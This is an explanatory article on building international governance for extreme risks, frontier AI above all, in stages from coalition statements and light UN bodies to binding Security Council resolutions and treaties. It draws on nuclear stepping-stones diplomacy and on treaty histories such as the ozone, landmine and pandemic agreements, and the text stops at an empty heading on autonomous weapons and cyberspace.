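# Step-by-step international frameworks for extreme risks: from light UN structures to a binding treaty

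## What is a step-by-step framework, and which UN decisions bind states?

A step-by-step international framework is a plan for managing a danger through a series of agreements, each more demanding than the one before. A group of governments begins with a joint statement. It then sets up modest shared work, such as an expert panel or a register of incidents, under a United Nations body. Later, the UN Security Council makes some of the duties legally binding, and finally states negotiate a treaty. Diplomats and researchers have proposed this route for extreme risks, above all those of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the relevant experience comes from older work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, pandemics and the environment.

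### Extreme risk

An extreme risk is a risk of harm so large or irreversible that societies could not recover and learn from it. Researchers usually grade such risks by severity. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, reserves "existential" for human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. It uses "global catastrophic" for events that could kill at least 10% of the world's population, or change humanity's course, but from which recovery is possible. The possibility of recovery means this second category doesn't quite fit the definition of extreme risk, but a world that had lost a tenth of its people would still be poorly placed to learn from the loss.

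The thresholds for extreme risks are not settled. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, while a group of climate researchers proposed in 2022 raising it to the loss of a quarter of humanity. Covid-19, with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps as many as 20 million in total, may meet the lowest threshold but falls far short of the 10% one. Even the 1918 influenza, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the people then alive, so governments have almost no direct experience of the disasters they are trying to prevent.

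Sundaram and Mani describe a scheme by Shahar Avin and colleagues that helps explain why each state can't simply look after itself. In this scheme, a global catastrophe requires a critical system that breaks down, a way for the damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or soften it. A large asteroid, for example, would throw up dust that blocked sunlight over much of the planet, and harvests would fail. A state can store food and strengthen its own defences, but the damage spreads mostly by routes outside its borders. Soot from a nuclear war between two other countries would cut harvests even in countries with no nuclear weapons.

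AI has the same feature. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A government can require such safeguards at home, but it is still exposed if a developer abroad releases a comparable model without them.

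Prevention is also a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. A country with 1% of the world's population that pays for a preventive measure bears the full cost but receives very roughly 1% of the protection. Much of the rest goes to people not yet born, who cannot vote. Governments left to themselves will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention.

Not every extreme risk needs everyone's help. In a 2022 test, the US space agency NASA changed an asteroid's path. A state that could do this to an incoming asteroid would protect the whole planet on its own. Pandemics and AI are harder, because the least careful participant can undo the work of the others.

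### The four stages

The first step is a coalition statement. A like-minded coalition is a group of states that agree on a goal and act together before the rest of the UN membership does. Its members can publish what they think the danger is and what they intend to do about it without anyone's permission.

The next step is a light structure, which is a body or process with no power to bind states, such as a dialogue, an expert panel, a working group or a voluntary register. Planetary defence, the effort to protect Earth from asteroids, has two such bodies, which grew out of recommendations by a UN committee on outer space in 2013. Observatories and agencies share what they see through the International Asteroid Warning Network, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to work out how they might deflect an object. Neither can order a government to do anything.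 Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered late in 2024, passed the network's threshold for action in January 2025, when astronomers put its chance of striking Earth above 1%. The network's members shared information with governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. Cooperation was surely easier because no state stands to gain from an asteroid.

In the next stage, the Security Council adopts a resolution that makes a few of the duties binding on all UN members at once. The last stage is a treaty, in which states can set out their obligations in detail and, if they can agree to, create an organisation to check that they comply.

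International law does not require this order. States could open treaty talks without any of the earlier steps, and the Council could act without a coalition's support. The sequence is a political bet that governments will find binding duties easier to accept once they share definitions and report incidents to one another.

### What each instrument can do

"Binding" means creating a legal duty under international law, by treaty or Security Council decision. Most UN documents create no such duty. The Charter of the United Nations sets the voting rules, and the UN's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on treaties. Chapter VII, cited in the table, is the part of the Charter that allows the Council to impose measures after finding a threat to the peace.

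| Instrument | What it is | Who adopts it, and by what vote | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | A public statement of shared views or aims | Any group of states; each decides for itself whether to join | Nobody in law | States drop or replace it; they need no formal exit |
| General Assembly resolution | A recommendation to states | All 193 UN members; a simple majority, or two thirds on important questions | No state, apart from internal UN matters such as the budget | A later resolution replaces it, or its mandate runs out |
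| Non-binding Security Council resolution | A recommendation or appeal | The 15 Council members; nine votes in favour and no veto | Nobody in law | A later resolution replaces it, or its purpose lapses |
| Binding Security Council resolution | A decision, usually under Chapter VII | The 15 Council members; nine votes in favour and no veto | All UN members | On a date in its own text, or when the Council adopts a new resolution, which a permanent member can veto |
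| Treaty | A written agreement between states under international law | Negotiating states adopt the text, by consent or, at a conference, by two thirds; each state then decides whether to ratify | Only the states that join, once it is in force | Under its own terms or those of the Vienna Convention, which also govern withdrawal |

In the General Assembly, every state has one vote and none has a veto. Recommendations on peace and security count as important questions, so they need two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 193 members vote yes or no, that is 129 votes, compared with 97 for an ordinary question. The Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies, so a majority can set up an expert panel even if a great power objects. However, the Assembly may not make recommendations about a dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks.

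The Security Council consists of five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. Any decision that is not about procedure needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This wording gives each permanent member a veto, so a single "no" from one of them defeats a resolution that the other fourteen members support. By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it pass without voting for it. A resolution also fails without a veto if seven members withhold their votes, because only eight remain.

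A UN Security Council resolution can contain recommendations or binding decisions. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions" of the Council, and whether a given paragraph is a decision depends mainly on its wording and legal basis. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so those measures can reach activity inside a country's laboratories and companies.

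### From negotiation to a treaty in force

A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that agree to it, and getting each state's agreement takes time. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes the usual process. Negotiators settle and adopt a text, and the treaty then opens for signature. In most large treaties, signing does not commit a state to the duties in the text. The state must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

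The government then seeks approval at home and may need new legislation. A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by ratifying it. A vote in parliament does not complete ratification, because the government must also deposit a formal document with the treaty's custodian, which for more than 550 treaties is the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can usually accede instead, in one step with the same legal effect. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a state may go decades without ratifying a treaty it has signed.

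Even then the treaty may not be in force, since the negotiators choose a threshold for that. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications or their equivalent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states listed in its annex, so any one of them can block it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The 2006 tropical timber agreement set a condition between these two, requiring 12 producer governments with at least 60% of the producers' votes and 10 consumer governments that account for 60% of imports. A low threshold lets a treaty enter into force quickly, but possibly without the states that matter most. The timber formula ensures that enough of both the producing and consuming sides take part, without naming any state that must join.

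States that want to act quickly can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. But under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then withdrew and built nuclear weapons.

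### The existing patchwork

States already have a good deal of binding law on extreme risks, but they built it one hazard at a time. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey from 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the arrangements for eight kinds of hazard. They found fragmented membership and mandates, weak enforcement even where treaties existed, and no central body with the power to coordinate a response or look ahead. Some details have since changed, though the overall picture has changed less.

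Of the extreme risks, nuclear weapons are covered by the most international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits lawful possession to the five states that had tested a weapon by 1968, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear activities. Those five states are also the permanent members of the Security Council, which enforces the treaty. Sundaram and Mani observe that the Council has enforced it only against the spread of weapons, never against the five for failing to disarm. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States and Russia, which hold well over 90% of the world's arsenals, have abandoned several of their bilateral agreements. New START, the last one limiting those arsenals, could not run past February 2026 under its own terms.

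The bans on chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in how they are enforced. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, the organisation behind the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no means of verification, although an engineered pathogen could kill far more people than a chemical weapon. A state that suspects a violation of the biological convention can complain to the Security Council. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, and the Council rejected its draft resolution, largely for lack of evidence. The 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using either kind of weapon in war binds more states than either convention, because states accept it as customary law, which applies to all of them whether or not they have joined a treaty.

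The main instrument for pandemics is the International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO). The regulations are binding, but a group of health specialists who reviewed their use during Covid-19 found that many countries had applied them only in part or deliberately ignored them. When the WHO declares an international emergency, the recommendations it issues are only advisory. Negotiators finished a new pandemic agreement in April 2025 after more than three years of talks. The WHO's assembly adopted it the next month, but adoption alone does not bind any state.

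Climate law rests on a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. States adopted it in 1992 and later added the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Rhodes and Kemp judged that climate governance dealt with average outcomes, neglected extreme ones, and had no dedicated mechanism for responding quickly if a tipping point approached. They also found almost no binding law on solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet. The amount of law on a hazard is evidently a poor guide to its danger, since no global organisation had a mandate to manage the risk from super-volcanoes, even though such eruptions occur far more often (about once in 17,000 years) than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts.

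AI was among the least governed areas on their map. In 2019, no international law directly governed the development of highly capable AI, and what governance existed came from companies and expert communities. Sundaram and Mani still singled out AI as a notable gap in 2025. Nearly all the progress since has been below the level of international law. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. Most of the effort remains voluntary, and no treaty or Security Council decision yet sets duties for all states on extreme risks from AI.

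## Why start with light structures instead of a treaty?

Most advocates of a gradual start would welcome a treaty on extreme AI risks, but they doubt that key governments would join one now. They would rather begin with something those governments might accept. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026), a speech in Geneva, the diplomat Thomas Greminger argued that the bar for cooperation can be rather low, because even rivals may cooperate if they see the same threat. The plan he endorsed would have states agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together, which he called "a rather light form of regulation". As evidence that divided governments can agree, he cited the recent UN convention on cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. Both are binding, so they support that claim more than they support starting with light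 structures.

Light agreements also have practical advantages. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe fully "hard" law as precise and binding, with a third party to apply it, and observe that states, companies and activists often prefer something softer. Governments can usually accept a non-binding text without parliamentary ratification, and can revise it quickly if it turns out to be wrong. Quick revision matters for AI because a test for dangerous capabilities can go out of date within months.

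Gradualists also make the stronger claim that light measures build the trust needed for heavier ones. Diplomats have been testing this idea in nuclear disarmament since 2019.

### The Stepping Stones Approach

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Members hold a review conference roughly every five years, and in 2000 and 2010 they agreed by consensus on lists of steps, such as bringing the test-ban treaty into force and banning the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in weapons). Progress soon stalled, and Ingram and Downman (2019) argue in *Stepping Stones to Disarmament* that this was because the steps were too large. Individual nuclear-armed states thought each step would damage their security, and often feared that even opening talks would create pressure they could not control.

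Paul Ingram, who then ran the British think tank BASIC, designed an alternative with the Swedish diplomat Andrés Jato. Sweden presented it to the treaty's members in April 2019. In June, ministers from sixteen states without nuclear weapons adopted it in Stockholm, and their coalition became known as the Stockholm Initiative.

Ingram and Downman list five characteristics of a stepping stone. It moves the world at least slightly towards disarmament, by building trust or capacity or by reducing the risk or importance of nuclear weapons. It does not require any state to accept a significant change in its position relative to a rival. States can take it now, without waiting for international relations to improve. It signals that they intend to go further, even if nobody has settled what comes next. It can take almost any form, from one government acting alone to a formal agreement among many.

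One example is negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear-armed states not to attack or threaten states without nuclear weapons. The established agenda calls for a global, legally binding promise, but an attempt to start talks on one failed in 2018. As a step toward that goal, one nuclear power could narrow the exceptions in its existing promise or ratify a protocol protecting the members of a regional nuclear-free zone.

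In *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (2024), Ingram describes a repeating process. Diplomats imagine the future they would like, but stay flexible about it so that it doesn't become a demand. They study why other governments are attached to their weapons, offer proposals as invitations, try something modest, and adapt. A counter-proposal counts as a success because the other side has joined in. Ingram compares international relations to a landscape of peaks and valleys, where a ball given one small push will probably roll back and only a series of pushes will get it to the next valley. On this view, a first step with no visible effect isn't evidence against the approach, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

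Even light measures can have drawbacks. Publishing more about an arsenal builds trust, but Ingram acknowledges that it can also expose weaknesses or show an aggressor how far it can safely go. Some officials in the nuclear powers also think he has the order backwards, and that relations between rivals must improve before states can safely rely less on nuclear weapons.

The coalition chose its proposals by starting with four aims from Sweden's *Unlocking disarmament diplomacy through a "stepping stone" approach* (2019). Measures should make nuclear weapons less central to policy, rebuild habits of cooperation, reduce the risk of nuclear use, or make arsenals more transparent and control materials and technology. In November 2019, officials from sixteen countries worked on ideas with four research institutes. One of the institutes, SIPRI in Stockholm, had held an expert meeting to prepare.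 Ministers adopted the results in Berlin in February 2020.

The Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping Stones for Advancing Nuclear Disarmament* contains 22 measures, ranging from crisis hotlines and standardised reports to visits to Hiroshima. Thirteen are for nuclear-armed states alone to carry out, and none of those states belonged to the coalition. Some measures also fail Ingram and Downman's test. Nuclear-armed states surely could not cut their arsenals, for example, without changing their strategic position.

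### The review conferences of 2022 and 2026

The early signs were good. The United States and Russia extended their New START treaty in 2021, as the coalition had urged, though the change of US president probably mattered more. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Sweden had wanted the next review conference to adopt. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Paul and Ingram (2023), in *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads*, report that people increasingly dismissed the pledge as a "bumper sticker".

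When the conference met in August 2022, 27 months late, its draft final document contained much of what the coalition wanted. It reaffirmed the commitments of 2000 and 2010, called on the nuclear powers to give their weapons a smaller role, and included specific measures to reduce risk. Russia rejected the text over its references to the occupied nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, so the draft was not adopted and has no legal or political status. Paul and Ingram think adoption would have been a substantial success, partly to the coalition's credit, though Ingram is judging his own design.

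The war also divided the coalition. Most members wanted its opening statement to condemn the invasion, but Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan thought this abandoned the neutrality a mediator needs, so they left their names off. Sweden and Finland had applied to join NATO that May, and some observers thought this damaged the group's credibility with Russia and China. The Government of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament* now lists 14 members, without Indonesia or New Zealand.

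In May 2026 a third NPT review conference in a row ended without an agreed document. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the final draft forward. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that several countries were prepared to block agreement this time, whereas Russia alone blocked it in 2022.

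The changes between drafts are better evidence about gradualism than the final deadlock. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, or a halt to making fissile material for weapons, while the passages on crisis communications, contacts between militaries and voluntary confidence-building became more detailed. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) blames the five nuclear powers for removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. Support for the test ban remained in the text despite strong American opposition.

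Even very light measures could fail. On the last day, the United States proposed saving only the paragraphs on improving the review process, but Russia and China objected and the proposal failed.

At the NPT Review Conference, the Stockholm Initiative said that the proposals from its first years "remain valid and essential", which suggests that many had not been carried out. New START had expired in February with nothing to replace it. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, nevertheless saw constructive discussion of reporting and risk reduction in the years before the conference. Direct talks there among the five nuclear powers also encouraged some observers.

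The approach seems to have improved the tone of the diplomacy and the wording of one draft, but it would be hard to trace any disarmament to it. Gradualists can fairly point out that the consensus rule allows any of about 190 states to block a text. A coalition that wants to run its own register of AI incidents doesn't need unanimous consent from that many states.

### How many states join, and how much they promise

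In *Pathways to international cooperation*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) ask how states move from one level or type of cooperation to another. An agreement can grow by adding states, requiring more of them, or turning voluntary commitments into legal ones. Climate negotiators started with a binding treaty that required little and that almost every state joined, then added duties. The six founding states of what became the European Union did roughly the reverse, accepting demanding rules first and admitting others later. The Stockholm Initiative and the similar proposals for AI start with voluntary commitments, with the hope of making them legally binding later.

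Stricter agreements usually attract fewer members. Suppose 20 states together create 100 units of risk a year and could choose one of three agreements. All 20 would join a register that leads each member to cut its own risk by 5%, ten would adopt a code of practice that leads to a 30% cut, and only three would accept a strict treaty that leads to an 80% cut.

If each state creates 5 units of risk, the ten that adopt the code create 50, and a 30% cut removes 15, more than either the register or the treaty removes. But two large states might instead create 32 units each and the other 18 states 2 each. If the large states will join only the register, the ten members of the code create 20 units, and the code removes only 6.

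| Agreement | Cut by each member | Members | Units removed if all states are alike | Units removed if two large states create most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 5% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Code of practice | 30% | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Strict treaty | 80% | 3 | 12 | 4.8 |

In the second case the three remove similar amounts. A strict treaty between only the two large states would remove 51.2 units, more than eight times as much as any of them. Frontier AI is closer to this case, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Some proposals therefore begin with a treaty between those two countries.

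The example also treats risks as if they simply add up, which understates the harm of leaving out a careless state when the danger is a pandemic or AI.

### The case against

One objection is that light agreements succeed only because they require so little. In the 1990s several scholars argued that states generally complied with their treaties despite little enforcement, and that patient management would deepen cooperation more than punishment would. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the facts but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states choose what goes into their treaties, and often choose duties that require little change. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

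If the 20 members of the register would have cut their risk by 4% anyway, the register has removed one unit of risk instead of five, even with perfect compliance. Its record is also weak evidence of how members would behave under a limit that required them to give something up, because they would be more tempted to cheat.

Stepping stones are especially open to this criticism because, as Ingram and Downman say, a state need not even regard its own step as significant. They answer that much of a step's value lies in the intention it signals and the further steps it makes possible, so a shallow start is part of the plan. That is coherent, but it means gradualists can't use full membership or punctual reporting as proof of success. They would need to show, for example, that a government disclosed something it would otherwise have kept secret, or that the second agreement required more than the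 first.

Critics also worry that a weak arrangement will take the place of a strong one. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a survey of official proposals, finds that some governments see measures against accidental or unintended nuclear war as groundwork for disarmament, while others, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, fear that these measures will distract from disarmament or replace it. When the Stockholm Initiative began, some campaigners thought it would draw attention away from the new treaty banning nuclear weapons. In an attempt to settle the matter, the 2022 draft called risk reduction "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament.

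In the 2026 drafts, the light measures expanded as the disarmament commitments shrank, which closely resembles what these critics feared. But the drafts would look the same if relations between the nuclear powers had simply worsened and negotiators had kept whatever they could. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats binding and non-binding rules as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists, and the nuclear record doesn't clearly show which of these relationships applied.

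Gradualists reply that there was no strong agreement for light structures to displace. By 2019 the UN's Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked for more than 20 years. Sweden also presented its stepping stones as compatible with every other approach.

Over ten years, the result of the example depends heavily on how likely a treaty is. Suppose a broad treaty, under which all 20 states cut their risk by 30%, could take effect at the start of year four. It would remove 30 units a year for seven years, or 210 in total. If the treaty has a probability *q* of arriving and states wait for it without a register, they can expect to remove 210*q* units.

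If they start with the register, they remove 15 units in the first three years. After that they remove 210 if the treaty arrives and 35 if they are left with the register. With *p* as the probability of a treaty once the register exists, the expected total is:

15 + 210*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 50 + 175*p*

If *q* is below about 24%, the register is the better choice even if it rules out the treaty. If *q* is 50%, the register is worthwhile only if it leaves the treaty with at least a 31% chance. If the register removes no risk by itself, its value depends only on whether it makes the treaty more or less likely. The concern that a weak agreement will replace a strong one is therefore most serious when the strong one is likely or the weak one does nothing useful.

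People who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) soon object to light structures mainly because they delay binding rules. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, welcomed calls for coordination but asked every country to impose binding rules immediately. He wants companies to need a licence before they develop or release AI systems, and executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wants to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and to ban companies from national markets if they fail basic safety requirements.

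These are national measures, so a government could adopt them and join a light international structure in the same month. An international limit would be harder to get because it would need the consent of the countries leading the AI race, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that Aguirre issued his demands. Gradualists are right about that difficulty, but their approach helps little if the danger arrives before the second stage.

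### When each argument holds

Whether light structures help depends largely on why states have not already made a strong agreement. If they misread one another or can't tell how serious the danger is, shared definitions, incident reports and joint tests may remove the obstacle. If they understand the proposed limits and don't want them, more information is unlikely to help. The nuclear powers are mostly in the second position. After half a century of talks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they know what disarmament would require.

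There is more left to learn about AI, including how to judge reliably how dangerous a model is. Governments don't yet share a method for this, and a light body could work on one. But the United States and China are also competing for an advantage that each understands well enough. They may therefore find it easier to cooperate against misuse by third parties than to agree on limits to their own systems. Greminger's statement in July 2026 that they were apparently exploring ways to keep malign actors away from the most powerful models fits this pattern.

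The gradualist case also holds only if the states that create most of the risk eventually take part and there is enough time for later stages. It is stronger if the first stage is useful by itself and members can check one another's conduct. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) similarly asks the nuclear powers for verifiable steps instead of pledges.

Starting with binding limits makes sense only if the leading AI states are willing to accept an international limit now, or if each is ready to restrain its own companies without waiting for the others. Both conditions are hard to meet, and if neither is met, insisting on a treaty first may leave governments with no agreement at all.

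## How often, and how fast, have light beginnings led to binding treaties?

Since the 1970s, groups of governments have made light beginnings on many dangers, and some of these ended in treaties. The table compares seven cases. For each, it shows the time from the first non-binding step that states took together on the subject to the adoption of a treaty, and to the treaty's entry into force. Where either had not happened by early December 2026, the table shows the time elapsed up to then.

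| Subject | First non-binding step | Treaty adopted | In force | Who stayed out | What moved it or held it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Research plan, March 1977 | Vienna Convention, March 1985 (8.0 years); Montreal Protocol, September 1987 (10.5 years) | September 1988 (11.5 years); January 1989 (11.8 years) | Nobody in the end; China and India waited until the early 1990s | Evidence of damage, substitute chemicals, trade limits, aid |
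| Landmines | Ottawa declaration, October 1996 | September 1997 (1.0 year) | March 1999 (2.4 years) | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | Campaigners and a coalition that did not wait for the great powers |
| Arms trade | General Assembly resolution, December 2006 | April 2013 (6.3 years) | December 2014 (8.0 years) | Russia, India; the United States signed but never ratified | A majority vote after three states blocked consensus |
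| Nuclear weapons ban | Oslo conference, March 2013 | July 2017 (4.3 years) | January 2021 (7.9 years) | All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies | Frustration with the lack of disarmament |
| Pandemics | Leaders' joint call, March 2021 | May 2025 (4.1 years) | Not yet, after 5.7 years | The United States left the talks; nobody can join yet | Covid-19, then a dispute over sharing pathogens and vaccines |
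| Autonomous weapons | Expert meeting, May 2014 | None after 12.6 years | – | Russia and the United States oppose a mandate for a binding treaty | Consensus rule |
| State conduct in cyberspace | General Assembly resolution, December 1998 | None after 28.0 years | – | Russia wants a treaty; most Western governments do not | Disagreement over whether existing law is enough |

The starting dates involve some judgement, because diplomats can nearly always point to an earlier meeting or resolution.

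### Ozone

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for advocates of a gradual approach. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years.

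The first joint response was a research plan, which 32 countries adopted in Washington in March 1977, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. (The UN Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention at 40* dates the adoption to 1976.) The plan had 21 points, including monitoring ozone, studying how its loss affects health and climate, and working out how to weigh the costs and benefits of controls. It did not require anyone to cut production, but the government experts who adopted it accepted that there might be a problem. A committee of the main research countries and international agencies then met regularly until the mid-1980s.

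Some governments went further on their own. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden began phasing out most CFC spray cans, and in 1980 the European Community agreed not to expand its capacity to make the two main CFCs. International progress was slow. Estimates of the likely damage varied widely from year to year, and according to UNEP, some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole theory.

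Governments decided in 1981 to draft a framework convention, and their legal experts negotiated it from January 1982 until March 1985. The Vienna Convention committed its members to cooperate on research and exchange data, but UNEP notes that it did not require them to control ozone-depleting chemicals. Twenty states signed it at the time, and most were slow to ratify it. They also agreed in Vienna to work towards a protocol with concrete measures.

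About two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force, states adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised countries to freeze their production and use of five CFCs and then halve them by about the end of the century. The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* reported in December 1988 that ratification by eight European countries and the European Economic Community had ensured the protocol would take effect. It did so on 1 January 1989, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

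The light stage lasted eight years, and the step from a weak treaty to a strong one took only two and a half. The years of preparation and the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer probably both contributed to the quick finish. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), a history by the environmental policy institute IISD, credits the discovery with spurring governments on. But governments had promised to work on a protocol before they knew about the hole, and by the time they learned of it, they had a scientific network and a group of experienced negotiators. Without that earlier work, they would probably have responded to the hole more slowly.

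The protocol also included measures that the research plan could not. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a fund for them has supported projects worth more than 4.2 billion dollars. In 1990 members tightened the controls, agreeing to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries up to the end of 1995. The two treaties now have 198 parties each.

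IISD judges that the protocol would not have worked if industry had lacked alternatives to the chemicals. The analogy with AI is weakest here, because no harmless substitute for a frontier model offers the same commercial and military advantages. The analogy may hold better for the trade provisions, since advanced models need specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

### Landmines and the arms trade

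The landmine treaty came much faster. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and its members take decisions by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa. In October, fifty of them agreed on a declaration, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

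Austria drafted a text, which states discussed at a series of meetings and adopted in Oslo the following September, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but did not get what it wanted. In December, 122 states signed the treaty without the United States.

Landmines were unusually well suited to a fast treaty. A ban on one cheap weapon, which most of the signatories could do without, needs no inspectorate and little technical detail. The count also starts late, because the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had been working since 1992 and the General Assembly had called for a halt to exports in December 1993. If that resolution counts as the first step, adoption took 3.8 years. Still, Ottawa was not a complete fluke, because a coalition led by Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions and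 went from a declaration in February 2007 to a treaty text in May 2008.

Several of the states with the largest landmine stocks stayed outside the landmine treaty. Campaigners hoped the ban would make the weapon disreputable everywhere, and for many years most countries that hadn't joined used few mines or none. The war in Ukraine has weakened that effect. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

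The Arms Trade Treaty began inside the UN. In December 2006 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on common standards for arms exports and to set up a group of experts. The United States cast the only vote against. It changed its position in 2009, but insisted that the treaty conference work by consensus.

This condition nearly ended the project. A first conference in July 2012 ended without agreement when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time. At a second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Members must refuse to export weapons that they know would be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes, and must assess the risks of other exports.

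China abstained in 2013 and joined in 2020. Russia, another large exporter, has not joined. The United States signed but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

### The nuclear ban and the pandemic agreement

Supporters of a nuclear ban followed the method used to ban landmines. In March 2013, Norway invited governments to Oslo to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. More than 120 governments attended, though the five recognised nuclear powers stayed away. After two more conferences and a UN working group, the General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, and 122 states adopted the treaty seven months later.

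In legal terms this is a clear success, and a fairly quick one, but the treaty binds none of the states that have nuclear weapons. Its supporters answer that the bans on chemical and biological weapons helped make those weapons shameful, so that even governments that use them now deny it. They argue that the same could happen with nuclear weapons over time. They may be right, but a change of attitude that takes several decades would be of limited use against a fast-moving technology.

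The pandemic agreement had the opposite problem, because it tried to include every country. In March 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, more than two dozen leaders and the head of the WHO called for a treaty. That December, the WHO's members decided to negotiate one and aimed to finish by May 2024, but they needed another year. The United States left the talks in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. That May, a committee of the WHO's assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

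Negotiators postponed the hardest question to an annex, which is meant to ensure that countries that quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens can get vaccines, tests and treatments in return. The annex is still unfinished, and states cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted it. After that, 60 states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

This case is weaker evidence about light structures than the others, because governments went from a joint call to treaty talks within nine months, without setting up much in between. It does count against the idea that a large enough disaster will make diplomacy quick, since the agreement still binds no country nearly six years after the leaders' call.

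### Autonomous weapons and cyberspace

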